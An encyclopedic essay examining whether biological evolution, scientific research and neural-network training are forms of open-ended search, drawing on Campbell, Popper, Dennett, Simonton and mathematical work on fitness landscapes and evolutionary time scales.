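# Whether evolution and scientific research are forms of open-ended search

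## What "search", "open-ended" and "pattern fitting" mean

Open-ended search is a process that produces new candidates, tests them and builds on those that pass, with no final goal at which it would stop. Many biologists, philosophers and computer scientists hold that evolution by natural selection and scientific research are both open-ended searches. Others hold that neither is a search at all, or that the likeness is too loose to explain anything. The psychologist Donald Campbell coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974 for the study of knowledge from an evolutionary point of view, but the debate is older. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, Campbell declined to be called the field's founder because the idea had been appearing for a hundred years or more. Neural networks, which learn by repeated adjustment to examples, have since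 become a third process in the comparison.

Mutations and hypotheses both introduce novelties, most of which fail, and natural selection and experiments remove the failures. Unlike mutations, though, hypotheses are usually meant to answer a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* also notes that traditional accounts of science describe it as converging on the truth, whereas biological evolution produces diversity and makes progress locally at most. People who agree on all of this still disagree about whether evolution and research are open-ended search, largely because they mean different things by "search".

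### The parts of a search

A search is a process that produces candidates, evaluates them and uses the results to decide what to keep or try next. For example, a program might search for the shortest road route between two towns. Its candidates are routes, and it makes new ones by varying old ones, for instance by swapping one stretch of road for another. The evaluator, which scores each candidate, adds up the kilometres. A memory holds the best route so far, and the next variations start from there. The search space is the set of all candidates the program could in principle reach, which here is every route the map allows. The objective is the measure, fixed in advance, by which the program scores every candidate. In this example, it is the length of the route.

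Search is useful where a good candidate is easier to recognise than to produce. The rules of chess define checkmate exactly but give no method for reaching it, so players and programs generate moves and evaluate what follows. The space of candidates must also have some order. If good candidates were scattered at random among bad ones, the score of one would carry no information about its neighbours, and no method would beat guessing. Limited time and resources also restrict the number of evaluations. *Structure of Intratumor Heterogeneity* (2013), a paper on tumours as evolving populations of cells, points out that this is true of biological evolution as well as engineering.

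An evaluator can select candidates without applying an objective. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who run evolution inside computers, describes two ways of selecting. Horse breeders choose which horses to mate based on the traits they want, and researchers automate this kind of choice by writing a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate. In natural selection, nobody writes a formula, and genetic material persists only if the organisms carrying it survive and reproduce.

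### Natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: members of a population differ, their differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring inherit those differences. Where all three hold, the types that reproduce more become more common. Let p be a type's current share of the population, w its fitness (its rate of growth from one generation to the next) and w̄ the mean fitness of the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the type's share in the next generation as p′ = p·w / w̄. Suppose half the moths in a wood are dark and half are pale, and dark moths leave 1.1 offspring for every 1.0 left by pale moths. The mean fitness is 1.05, so the dark share rises from 50 per cent to 0.5 × 1.1 / 1.05, or about 52.4 per cent. If nothing else changes, it passes 99 per cent within fifty generations.

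The equation only redistributes shares among types that already exist. New types come from mutation (copying errors in the genes) and recombination (the reshuffling of parental genes), neither of which anticipates what the organism needs. Together, these processes and selection have all the parts of a search. Genotypes (genetic sequences) are the candidates, survival and reproduction are the evaluator, and the living population is the memory. But organisms can also change the environment in which they are evaluated. Lewontin later objected to the idea that organisms merely fit themselves to a ready-made environment. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, beavers build dams, and the first photosynthetic organisms turned an oxygen-poor planet into an oxygen-rich one. Unlike a route, which leaves the map unchanged, a lineage can change the conditions that will test its own descendants.

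### Training a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cat". In supervised learning, the trainers supply examples that pair an input with the correct output. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The usual way to lower the loss is gradient descent. A program calculates how a small increase in each weight would change the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Each weight w becomes w − η·dL/dw, where L is the loss and η is the step size. For example, suppose a network has a single weight that multiplies its input, and the input 2 should give 6. At w = 1, the output is 2 and the loss, measured as squared error, is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so a step size of 0.05 moves the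 weight to 1.8 and cuts the loss to 5.76. Further steps bring the weight close to 3.

Pattern fitting is the general name for adjusting a model so that its outputs match given examples. Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, this way, using passages of existing text as examples and the next word or fragment of a word as the correct output. They usually then train the models further, often by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and a program adjusts it according to a reward. This requires a score for the action taken but no example of the right one. A neural network can therefore learn by methods other than pattern fitting, and an argument about supervised learning may not hold for a network that has also learned from rewards.

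### Three strengths of the claim

Calling evolution or research a search may mean only that an observer can identify candidates, something that evaluates them and something that retains the results. This descriptive claim is easy to satisfy, and it holds for all the processes discussed so far.

| | Route-finding program | Natural selection | Scientific research | Supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
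| Candidates | Routes | Genotypes | Hypotheses, methods | Settings of the weights |
| Source of new candidates | Changes to earlier routes | Mutation and recombination | Conjecture, analogy, accident | A step calculated from the slope of the loss |
| Evaluator | Total distance | Survival and reproduction | Experiment, proof, criticism | Loss on the examples |
| Memory | Best route so far | The living population | Publications, teaching, instruments | The current weights |
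| Objective fixed in advance? | Yes | Disputed | Often for a project; disputed for science as a whole | Yes |

A description can fit something without explaining it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) observes that even a brick has an objective in a loose enough sense, since we can always say it aims to behave exactly as it does. Philosophers of science have a similar worry about models borrowed from biology. Michael Ruse distinguishes between using evolution as an analogy to suggest ideas about science and using it to justify conclusions about science. The descriptive claim supports only the first use.

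The mechanism claim is stronger because it requires that variation, evaluation and retention actually take place and produce the result. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does no searching. The search happened earlier, when a designer considered possible shapes. Hubinger and colleagues use this example to argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and cannot be inferred from its behaviour. By "optimizer" they mean a system that internally searches for options that score well on some objective. Likewise, in their account, gradient descent searches through possible weights, but the image classifier it produces generally does no searching when it labels a photograph. They add that a network could in principle learn to run a search itself, for instance by comparing plans.

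The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes the mechanism claim for evolution without reservation. The Nature Institute, a research organisation in New York State, quotes him as calling natural selection a "mindless" algorithm with "guaranteed results". Watson (2012), a researcher at the University of Southampton, accepts that natural selection occurs and produces adaptation, but doubts that knowing this is enough to know how evolution works. Watson compares evolution to sorting. Bubblesort and Bitonicsort, two standard methods for putting a list of numbers in order, both work entirely by comparing two numbers at a time and swapping them if they are in the wrong order. They differ only in how they arrange these comparisons, yet for a list of 1,024 numbers Bubblesort needs 523,776 comparisons and Bitonicsort 28,160. Evolution could likewise depend on natural selection at every step and still be a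 different algorithm, because of how populations and bodies structure who competes with whom. The comparison shows only that this is possible, and Watson concedes that the relevant facts about biology are still missing. In *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), a workshop report, the complexity researcher David Krakauer raises a related doubt, asking whether computer scientists have made too much of natural selection as a method of optimization and neglected other concepts in the same family.

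The strongest claim is the searcher claim, that someone or something is looking for something. A chemist who wants a better battery material is clearly a searcher, but few people who call evolution a search mean that it has a searcher. According to Hubinger and colleagues, most organisms, including plants, are not "trying" to achieve anything; they follow routines that evolution has already selected. Humans do have goals, and these can run against reproductive success, as when a couple decides not to have children. Evolution can therefore produce organisms that have goals without having any itself. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an evocative analogy for machine learning and do not expect the analogy to stand up to intense scrutiny.

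Calling evolution a search therefore requires a different argument from calling science one. The mechanism of evolution is well established, at least in outline, but nobody is doing the searching. Researchers do search, and the dispute is over whether they succeed because they try many things and keep what works, or because they reason their way to good ideas before any trial.

### Open-endedness

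A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new and significant things with no final goal. A lineage of organisms, for example, has no final form to reach and keeps changing for as long as it survives, whereas the route-finding program stops when it has found the shortest route.

The term "open-ended evolution" comes from artificial life, the field that tries to build lifelike systems in software, robots and chemistry. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, trace it to papers of the 1990s and collect several definitions. In the plainest, given by Tim Taylor in 1999, the parts of the system go on evolving new forms "rather than grinding to a halt" at some optimal or stable position. Other definitions require that complexity could increase indefinitely, or that the possible types far outnumber the individuals in any realistic population. Dolson and colleagues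 instead listed signs that a system is not open-ended, such as a population that has stopped changing.

Lavin, Krakauer and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation Intelligence*, distinguish processes that do not stop from processes that have no specific objective. A process can have either property without the other. The search for ever larger prime numbers has a fixed objective but never ends, because there are infinitely many primes. A simulated robot rewarded only for reaching new places has no set destination, but in a walled maze it will run out of new places. Running forever is also not enough to make a process open-ended. A random number generator can run forever, but Lavin and colleagues point out that the measured complexity of its output eventually levels off.

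Which novelties count may depend on the observer. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, imagine a system that keeps designing aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, an engineering student could learn a great deal, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them. They turn this idea into a formal definition and consider the system open-ended only from the student's point of view.

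Some definitions of "open-ended" include search. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) mentions one such definition: continuous exploration of a vast and changing space without explicit end goals. Adopting this definition assumes that open-ended evolution is a search. It is better to keep open-endedness and search separate, since some critics argue that evolution is not a search precisely because it is open-ended.

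### The main positions

Campbell held that every gain in knowledge, from the blind movements of bacteria to science, comes from blind variation and selective retention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes related schemes by Karl Popper, Richard Dawkins, David Hull, Gary Cziko and Henry Plotkin. According to *Structure of Intratumor Heterogeneity*, the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution in 1932 as a search through a space of all possible combinations of genes. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, treated scientific discovery as a form of problem solving, which he saw as search through a space of possibilities. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue for search without an objective, in which the most ambitious discoveries come to those who follow what is new and interesting.

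The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman rejects the idea of a search space altogether, because nobody could list in advance what evolution might produce. In a separate dispute about neural networks, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that a model which only imitates examples cannot evaluate what it produces and so cannot make discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. Hubinger and colleagues view training itself as a search whose candidates are settings of the weights, which counts against any sharp contrast between fitting and searching.

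## The view that evolution and science both work by trial and selection

Organisms suit their environments, animals see roughly what is in front of them, and scientific theories match much of the world they describe. In *Where Guesses Come From*, the philosophers Stein and Lipton (1989) recount Donald Campbell's view that all three kinds of fit have the same explanation, which he called blind variation and selective retention. Candidates appear without prior knowledge of which will succeed, and only the successful ones last. Campbell applied the idea to creative thought in 1960 and set out a full evolutionary theory of knowledge in 1974.

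### Campbell's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A genuine gain in knowledge goes beyond what the knower already knows.
2. Existing knowledge cannot show which step beyond it is the right one. If it could, the knower would already have the answer.
3. At that point, the knower can only try something without knowing whether it will work.
4. Most such trials fail, so knowledge grows only where something removes the failures and keeps the successes.

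Campbell counted adaptation as a form of knowledge, so the "knower" can be a person, an animal or a whole lineage of organisms. In *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, the philosopher Kronfeldner (2009) quotes Campbell's conclusion, from his 1960 paper, that real gains came from "explorations going beyond the limits of foresight or prescience".

Campbell argued that sight and expertise are shortcuts, produced by earlier trials, that now stand in for further trials. He was answering the objection that people and animals do not seem to fumble like this most of the time. A driver sees a wall and steers around it, and an experienced doctor may recognise an illness at a glance. An animal without sight or hearing might find its way by bumping into things, each collision being a failed trial. A bat instead sends out pulses of sound, and the echoes show which directions are blocked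 before it flies into anything. According to *Variations in Variation and Selection*, some models treat vision, echolocation, sonar and radar as variation and selection, but these are less widely accepted than other examples.

Campbell used the term "vicarious selector" for stored knowledge that rejects bad candidates in place of the environment. For example, a chemist can reject a reaction on paper because it would create matter from nothing, without running the experiment. Heylighen (1995) explains in *Evolutionary Epistemology* that such a selector can itself vary and be selected by another at a higher level, which produces a nested hierarchy. Evolution produced the chemist's brain, generations of failed experiments produced the rules of chemistry, and the chemist uses both to select among ideas.

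In *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology*, the cognitive scientist Heintz (2018) says Campbell claimed both that blind variation and selection produced these shortcuts and that each shortcut still uses blind variation and selection when it operates. Heintz largely accepts the first claim for evolved abilities, but finds little support in cognitive psychology for the second.

### What Popper, Dennett and Cziko add

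The philosopher of science Karl Popper reached a similar view at about the same time. He held that scientists put forward conjectures and then try to refute them. He rejected the belief that theories come from gathering enough observations, which he mocked as the "bucket theory" of the mind. Kronfeldner reports that Popper compared it to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which the environment moulds organisms directly and selection plays no part. For Popper, an observation can eliminate a theory but cannot supply one. He also stressed that people can select ideas through criticism, which other animals cannot do. Once an idea is stated in words, others can criticise it and its author can abandon it and survive, whereas a lineage of organisms with a fatal defect dies out.

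Daniel Dennett calls the common pattern generate-and-test, and explains why its results can look like foresight. In an example that Stein and Lipton quote, a swindler writes to a list of gamblers, telling half of them that a team will win its next match and the other half that it will lose. The next week the swindler writes only to those who received the correct prediction, and splits them in half again. If the list starts with 3,200 names, 100 people will have received only correct predictions after five weeks, and some may pay for a sixth. They see no failures because the wrong predictions went to other people. Likewise, we mostly see the organisms that survived and the theories that scientists published.

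Dennett also distinguishes Skinnerian creatures (named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner), which test an action by performing it, from Popperian creatures, which first test it against a mental model of the world. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022), the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who has long defended Campbell's theory, uses this distinction to separate external from internal selection.

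*Universal Selection Theory* (Cziko, 1995) extends the principle to antibodies, connections in the brain, technology and computer programs. The immune system, for example, makes a great variety of antibodies before it meets an infection, then multiplies the cells whose antibodies happen to bind to the pathogen. Cziko contrasts selection with instruction, in which the environment shapes something directly, as when a locksmith inserts a blank key into a lock and uses the marks left by the lock's interior to cut a key that fits. In *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, another chapter of the same book, Cziko objects that Lamarck's instructionist theory relied on processes that were already "smart" without explaining their smartness, whereas natural selection needs no smart process at the start.

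Cziko nevertheless thinks Campbell goes too far if he means that every process that produces fit works by selection. Neural networks trained by gradient descent are a counterexample because they adjust to their task by instruction. Cziko falls back on the claim that any instructing mechanism able to produce new adaptations must itself have arisen through selection. In 2026 Richard Sutton revived Campbell's principle in the dispute over whether these neural networks can make discoveries.

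### Do scientists guess blindly?

Scientists choose their guesses with a problem in mind, whereas mutations do not occur because an organism needs them. In Stein and Lipton's example, an astronomer's new conjecture is usually about asteroids rather than steroids. The philosopher Paul Thagard raised this objection to Campbell's comparison in 1980, writing that, unlike genes, "theories have people trying to make them better".

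The force of the objection depends on what "blind" means. Biologists mean that mutation is undirected, not that every change is equally likely. Some parts of a genome mutate more often than others, and ultraviolet light or chemicals can raise the rate. Kronfeldner takes a definition of directed mutation from the philosopher Elliott Sober, which the earlier example of pale and dark moths can illustrate. Mutation in the moths would be directed if changes from pale to dark were more frequent than changes from dark to pale because dark moths leave more offspring. A chemical that happened to favour the dark mutation would not make it directed.

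In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria become resistant to a virus by chance mutation or in response to the virus. They grew many separate cultures and exposed each one to the virus. If the virus had caused the resistance, every culture should have had a similar number of survivors. If resistance had arisen by chance beforehand, most cultures should have had few survivors, while those in which the mutation came early should have had very many. The counts varied enormously, which is consistent with chance mutation.

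Scientific ideas do not arise independently of the factors that select them. August Kekulé, who proposed in the nineteenth century that the benzene molecule is a ring, used his knowledge of chemistry both to form the hypothesis and to judge it. Kronfeldner uses the term "coupling" for cases like this, in which part of what decides whether an idea survives also influences which ideas occur to someone. One case is weak evidence, especially as nobody knows exactly what Kekulé was thinking, but psychologists have found that experts usually do better than novices on problems that call for some creativity. If prior knowledge had no influence on which ideas came up, expertise would help only in choosing among them.

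Heintz finds the same coupling in whole scientific communities, where the knowledge that leads to an idea can also be part of the reason others accept it. Newton invented calculus to solve problems in mechanics, and its usefulness there helped it spread.

Campbell later suggested replacing "blind" with "unjustified", meaning that nobody knows in advance whether a candidate will succeed. Kronfeldner separates the three meanings of "blind", which lead to different conclusions about evolution and science.

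| Meaning of "blind" | What it requires | Genetic mutation | Scientific hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every candidate is equally likely | No | No |
| Undirected | What would make a candidate succeed does not make it likelier to appear | Yes | No |
| Unjustified | Nobody knows in advance whether the candidate will succeed | Yes | Yes |

Campbell's four steps establish only that new ideas are unjustified. Someone who doesn't know the answer can still guess far better than chance. For example, a locksmith who doesn't know which of ten keys opens an unfamiliar lock will try the keys of the right make first.

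### Where the guidance comes from

Stein and Lipton accept that scientists' guesses are guided, and ask where that guidance came from. They call anything that restricts the hypotheses scientists produce a heuristic, a term already central to Herbert Simon's account of discovery. A heuristic can be a general rule, such as proposing only testable hypotheses. It can also be an old theory that a new one must resemble, or a solved problem that serves as a model for the next.

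Stein and Lipton compare heuristics to the half-wing of a bird's ancestor, which was useless for flight but may have been good for trapping insects. Once the half-wing existed, a wing became possible. When an existing trait takes on a function it was not selected for, biologists call this preadaptation or exaptation. A heuristic likewise makes some conjectures possible and others unlikely. It may come from an earlier heuristic, but the chain cannot go back forever, so they conclude that it must start with either something innate or a blind guess. We tend to overlook the blind guesses because scientists make them unconsciously, forget the failures, or later make up good reasons for the lucky ones.

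Kronfeldner answers that a half-wing limits which mutations can lead to a viable body but does not make useful mutations more frequent, whereas a scientist's knowledge does make useful ideas more frequent. It does so because it is also part of the environment that selects those ideas. A chemist's ideas are selected partly by chemical knowledge, which is the product of earlier selection among chemical ideas, while the trees in a giraffe's environment are not the product of earlier selection among giraffes. Past selection therefore explains why the chemist has this knowledge, but not how the knowledge leads to good guesses. Some animals, such as beavers, also alter the environment that selects them, but a dam changes which beavers survive without causing mutations that suit life in a pond.

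In 1908 the mathematician Henri Poincaré proposed that ideas combine blindly below the level of awareness and that only the promising combinations surface, though he admitted he had no evidence for this. In experiments that Kronfeldner describes, Colleen Seifert and colleagues (1995) found that a longer break from a problem did not by itself make sudden insight more likely. Insight became much more likely when people had reached an impasse before the break and then came across a chance cue during it. We would not expect this pattern if insight came from unconscious trial and error. People met the cue by chance, but they could use it only because they had already worked on the problem. The experiments do not support unconscious trial and error, though they do not rule it out.

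Innate heuristics raise a further difficulty. A defender of Campbell could say that these were also gained blindly, because they arose through mutation and natural selection. Stein and Lipton reject this defence by imagining beings born with every belief they will ever hold, all produced by natural selection. Such beings would never guess at anything, yet the defence would count their beliefs as the result of blind trial. We would then learn nothing about thinking from the principle except that thinkers evolved. Cziko's fallback has the same weakness when people use it to support a claim about science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that explaining how brains evolved does not justify applying the same model to the growth of knowledge.

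### Degrees of blindness

Simonton replies to the guided-variation objection by treating blindness as a matter of degree. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is the initial probability that the person comes up with it. The second, u, is how useful it turns out to be, and the third, v, is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. An idea is blind to the extent that v is low. Simonton then defines its creativity as

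c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

and its sightedness, the degree to which it comes from established expertise, as

s = p × u × v.

When a mathematician solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula, p, u and v are all 1, so sightedness is 1 and creativity is 0. A useful idea (u = 1) with p and v both at 0.5 scores 0.25 on both measures. Simonton takes this as proof that an idea can be guided and blind at the same time.

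Kronfeldner had already rejected talk of degrees of blindness in Simonton's earlier work, on the grounds that "undirected" means no coupling at all, so a process can be more or less guided but not more or less undirected. The two positions are compatible because Kronfeldner asks what caused the idea to appear, while Simonton asks what the person knew about it at the time. For example, long experience can lead a chemist to a hypothesis that the chemist is still quite unsure about. Blindness in Simonton's sense can therefore come in degrees, but this does not make the generation of ideas similar to undirected mutation.

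### A worked case: the base pairs of DNA

In early 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick were trying to work out the structure of DNA at Cambridge. Other researchers' work guided them to look for a helix. X-ray studies by Rosalind Franklin and Maurice Wilkins in London pointed to one, and Linus Pauling had shown with a protein that building models could reveal such a structure. The remaining puzzle was how four chemical units called bases (adenine, thymine, guanine and cytosine) fitted together inside the helix.

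Chemistry also guided the choice of candidates. The four bases could pair like with like, or they could form two unlike pairs in one of three ways. Simonton's account likewise gives Watson four combinations, one of which had to be right, and so puts v at about 0.25 for each. The choice among the four was blind in the sense of unjustified, but it had some direction, since Watson began with like-with-like pairs partly because adenine molecules were known to bond with one another in crystals.

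That attempt failed. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared their office, pointed out that the textbook diagrams Watson had relied on showed the bases in the wrong chemical form. Donohue's presence was luck, but his correction came from expert knowledge, so this step combined chance and guidance. Watson then cut the corrected shapes out of cardboard and moved them about without knowing which arrangement would fit, which was the most clearly blind part of the work. He noticed that adenine joined to thymine has the same outline as guanine joined to cytosine, so both pairs fit inside a regular helix. He judged the arrangements by whether the shapes matched, and the successful pairing went into the finished model.

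The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had already found that DNA contains about as much adenine as thymine and as much guanine as cytosine. Simonton notes that Watson did not use this result, although it would have made his search far more sighted. If the right pairing was no more likely than the others to come up first, then p and v were both 0.25, u was 1, and the formulas give a creativity of 0.75 × 1 × 0.75, or about 0.56. Had Watson reasoned from Chargaff's figures and become certain of the answer, p and v would have been close to 1 and creativity close to 0, even though the structure and its importance to biology would have been the same.

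### Whether the principle is a tautology

Simonton's formula for creativity contains the factor 1 − v, so an idea whose usefulness the person fully knew in advance scores zero. Creative ideas are therefore at least partly blind by definition, and Simonton admits that this claim now looks tautological. Campbell (1991), in *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, called it a "truism" that nobody can know for certain in advance and that some trial and error is essential, though he was writing about social policy.

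Defenders reply that the principle does rule something out. Cziko quotes one who points out that we can imagine a world in which knowledge comes through prayer or meditation, and that many philosophers have believed in passive learning from experience, which the principle rules out. This answers the charge that the principle is completely empty, but it leaves the principle with few opponents, since its present critics do not believe in passive learning or perfect foresight either. Kronfeldner concludes that the principle then amounts to the familiar fact that people make mistakes and have to check their ideas. Heintz has no objection to the principle in the abstract but finds it inadequate for explaining how particular ideas arise and spread.

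Stronger versions of this view can be wrong. The claim that scientists' ideas are undirected, for example, conflicts with what psychologists know about expertise. Stein and Lipton say their own version would be false if every heuristic were innate. They argue that this is unlikely, since many heuristics belong to a single field and change much faster than genes do. But showing that heuristics are acquired would not settle whether they began as blind guesses, because someone might learn a heuristic from a teacher or work it out from other knowledge. Heintz doubts that learning works by blind variation and selection at all.

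Simonton predicts more specifically that if creators do not know in advance what will work, they will produce many useless variants, the quality of their attempts will rise and fall unpredictably, and they will sometimes return to an idea they had set aside. Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* include both surplus variants and returns to earlier ideas. The theory would fail as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people typically got their best ideas on the first try. A single such case would not refute it, because Simonton also classes a lucky first guess as blind. Testing the theory requires a large, representative set of well-documented discoveries, which Simonton recommends compiling.

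A favourable result would show how much trial and error remains once knowledge has narrowed the options. It would not show that scientists' guesses are undirected, because well-informed guesses can also fail many times before one succeeds. Simonton expects the amount of trial and error to differ between fields. On his account, physicists should need fewer blind trials than artists because they agree more about what counts as a good result and how to reach it.

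## The view that evolution searches a space of possible genomes

Many biologists picture every possible genome as a point in a space and ask how a population that moves through it by small mutations could find the few genomes that work. Because mutations are undirected, only selection can guide this search, and it acts after the mutations have happened.

### Landscapes and word games

Biologists call Sewall Wright's picture of this space a fitness landscape. Each location is a genotype, its height is the genotype's fitness, and two genotypes are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other. Selection tends to move a population uphill. A peak is a genotype fitter than all its neighbours, and a landscape with many peaks is "rugged". Wright thought that selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak" (quoted in Kaznatcheev 2013, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria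 in static fitness landscapes*), but he worried that much higher peaks might lie beyond valleys of lower fitness, which a population could not cross by selection alone.

A gene of 1,000 bases has 3,000 neighbours, meaning sequences that differ from it at one base, because each base can change into any of three others. A drawing of hills and valleys leaves out most of these neighbours, so a population that seems stuck in the drawing may have a way around the valley. In one of Kaznatcheev's examples, the population gains a mutation at another site, makes the change that the valley had blocked, and then loses the extra mutation.

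The biologist John Maynard Smith applied the same idea to proteins in 1970. He compared their evolution to a game in which players change one letter at a time and every step must be a real word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Evolution can reach new working proteins even if they are as rare among chains of amino acids as English words are among strings of letters, provided that single changes connect them. *A New Take on John Maynard Smith's Concept of Protein Space* gives each word a fitness value, which turns the game into a small fitness landscape.

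### The size of the space

A sequence of L letters from an alphabet of K letters has K^L possible forms. DNA has four letters, so a stretch of ten bases has 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible forms. Proteins are built from twenty amino acids, so a protein 300 amino acids long has 20^300, or about 10^390. Far fewer sequences are within one or two changes of a working protein. Kell and Roberts (2026), in *How far can you go?*, count 5,700 variants that differ from a protein of this length by one amino acid and about 16 million that differ by two.

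Richard Dawkins illustrated the problem with a monkey that types at random until it produces "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". With 27 keys and 28 characters, it would need about 10^40 attempts. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* explains that the task becomes easy if each correct letter stays in place. Each position then takes 27 keystrokes on average, or 756 for the whole phrase.

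Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, turned this idea into a theorem to answer the claim that evolution has not had enough time. In their model, a player guesses every letter of a hidden word at random, learns which guesses are correct, keeps those and guesses the others again. The number of rounds follows in four steps:

1. A letter is still wrong after r rounds with probability (1 − 1/K)^r.
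2. All L letters are right within r rounds with probability [1 − (1 − 1/K)^r]^L, since the guesses are independent.
3. The game lasts as long as its slowest letter. Averaging over all the possibilities gives a mean of about (ln L + 0.577) / ln(K/(K − 1)) + 1/2 rounds, where ln is the natural logarithm.
4. For a large alphabet, ln(K/(K − 1)) is close to 1/K, so the mean grows roughly as K ln L.

The logarithm appears because each round corrects about the same fraction of the remaining errors. For K = 4 and L = 10, the formula gives 10.5 rounds, and the exact mean is about 10.7. After ten rounds, each letter has a 94 per cent chance of being right, and the whole word has a 56 per cent chance. A player who had to start over after every failure would need 1,048,576 rounds on average.

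Wilf and Ewens also apply the model to a genome in which each of 20,000 genes could be replaced by a better version. They suppose that a favourable mutation has a 1 in 40 chance of arising in any given gene each year, and calculate that replacing them all would take about 390 rounds. Taken literally, this means that all 20,000 genes would improve within four centuries. That is far too fast, because a favourable mutation takes many generations to spread and often dies out by chance first, as Wilf and Ewens partly acknowledge. Their result refutes the claim that evolution needs K^L trials, but it can't be used to estimate how long evolution took.

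The model assumes that selection acts on each letter independently. Wilf and Ewens defend this for separate genes, arguing that a population keeps a better gene for the eye when a better gene for the liver spreads. The assumption is less likely to hold within a gene because of epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on others. Suppose two amino acids with opposite charges hold a protein together. Replacing either one breaks the bond and harms the protein, but replacing both with a third kind may restore or even improve the protein.

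The model also has a single hidden word, whereas natural selection favors any sequence that works better than the present one. In this respect the model makes the search harder than it is in evolution.

Kell and Roberts note that without epistasis, or interaction between positions in a sequence, finding the best protein of N amino acids would require comparing 20N options instead of 20^N. Some short molecules have little epistasis. Kell and Roberts report a test of all 1,048,576 ten-base sequences for binding to a target protein, in which the bases interacted very little. Longer and more complex molecules usually have more epistasis.

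### Landscapes on which the search is slow

Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, ask how long a population takes to find a function it lacks. Wilf and Ewens let every correct letter raise fitness, but Chatterjee and colleagues suppose that a sequence gains no advantage until it comes within some distance of a working one. Their target is a particular sequence and every sequence that differs from it in at most a given fraction of positions. The fitness landscape is flat everywhere else, so the population drifts.

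Drift tends to carry a population away from such a target. Two random DNA sequences differ at about three quarters of their positions, because DNA has four letters, so a sequence that matches the target better than this will lose correct letters faster than it gains them. If the target allows errors at fewer than three quarters of positions, the expected time to reach it grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For a gene of 1,000 bases, a target that allows errors at half the positions contains only about one in 10^64 possible sequences. Even at one division every 20 minutes, bacteria would have had only about 10^14 generations in 3.5 billion years.

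Chatterjee and colleagues prove that running many independent searches in parallel does not solve the problem when they start far from the target. Scattering many targets at random through the space need not solve it either. They propose that evolution succeeds by repeatedly starting close to a target. Gene duplication, for example, gives an organism a spare copy of a gene, and that copy may be only a few mutations away from a new function. If it is two mutations away in a gene of 1,000 bases, the chance that the next two mutations are the right ones is 2/3,000 × 1/3,000, or one in 4.5 million. Most copies will mutate away from the target without reaching it, but the number of attempts required grows only as a power of the gene's length.

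Experiments give this proposal mixed support. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which some bacteria carried two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein. These bacteria accumulated more mutations than bacteria with one copy, but did not consistently evolve a new colour faster. One copy often stopped working before it could take on a new function.

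In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), the biologist Claus Wilke accepts the mathematics but rejects the flat landscape. He objects that the proposed solution merely drops the assumption that created the difficulty, which reduces the paper to the tautology that evolution succeeds on landscapes where it can succeed. This is a little unfair, because Chatterjee and colleagues also show that starting nearby is not enough unless that start recurs many times. But Wilke is right that only evidence can settle which landscapes exist. He cites an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, so evolution can reach some new functions from existing sequences. Wilke considers the main open problem to be how close together different useful functions usually lie.

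A population can also gain fitness at every step and still take exponentially long to reach a peak. Kaznatcheev proves this for a standard model in which each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of two other sites. On some of these landscapes, every uphill path from certain starting points is exponentially long. A mutation can switch between helpful and harmful as other sites change, so a population may gain, lose and regain it many times. The process is like a puzzle in which freeing the last ring requires moving all the earlier rings on and off, and each extra ring doubles the number of moves.

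A population can take a very long time to reach the top of a fitness landscape even when there is only one peak. Kaznatcheev describes single-peaked landscapes with n sites where every starting point has a route to the top of fewer than n steps. A population that takes uphill steps at random will usually miss the short route, and the expected number of steps grows exponentially with the cube root of n. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) finds very long climbs even where the network of interactions between sites is close to a simple chain.

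These are worst cases. If a mutation that helps in one genotype never harms in another, any uphill path reaches the peak in at most n steps. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) identifies a larger class of landscapes on which climbing is fast. In *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, Kaznatcheev (2019) suggests that hard landscapes could allow open-ended evolution in a finite space, because a population could keep improving without ever reaching a peak. How common hard landscapes are in nature remains "an open empirical question".

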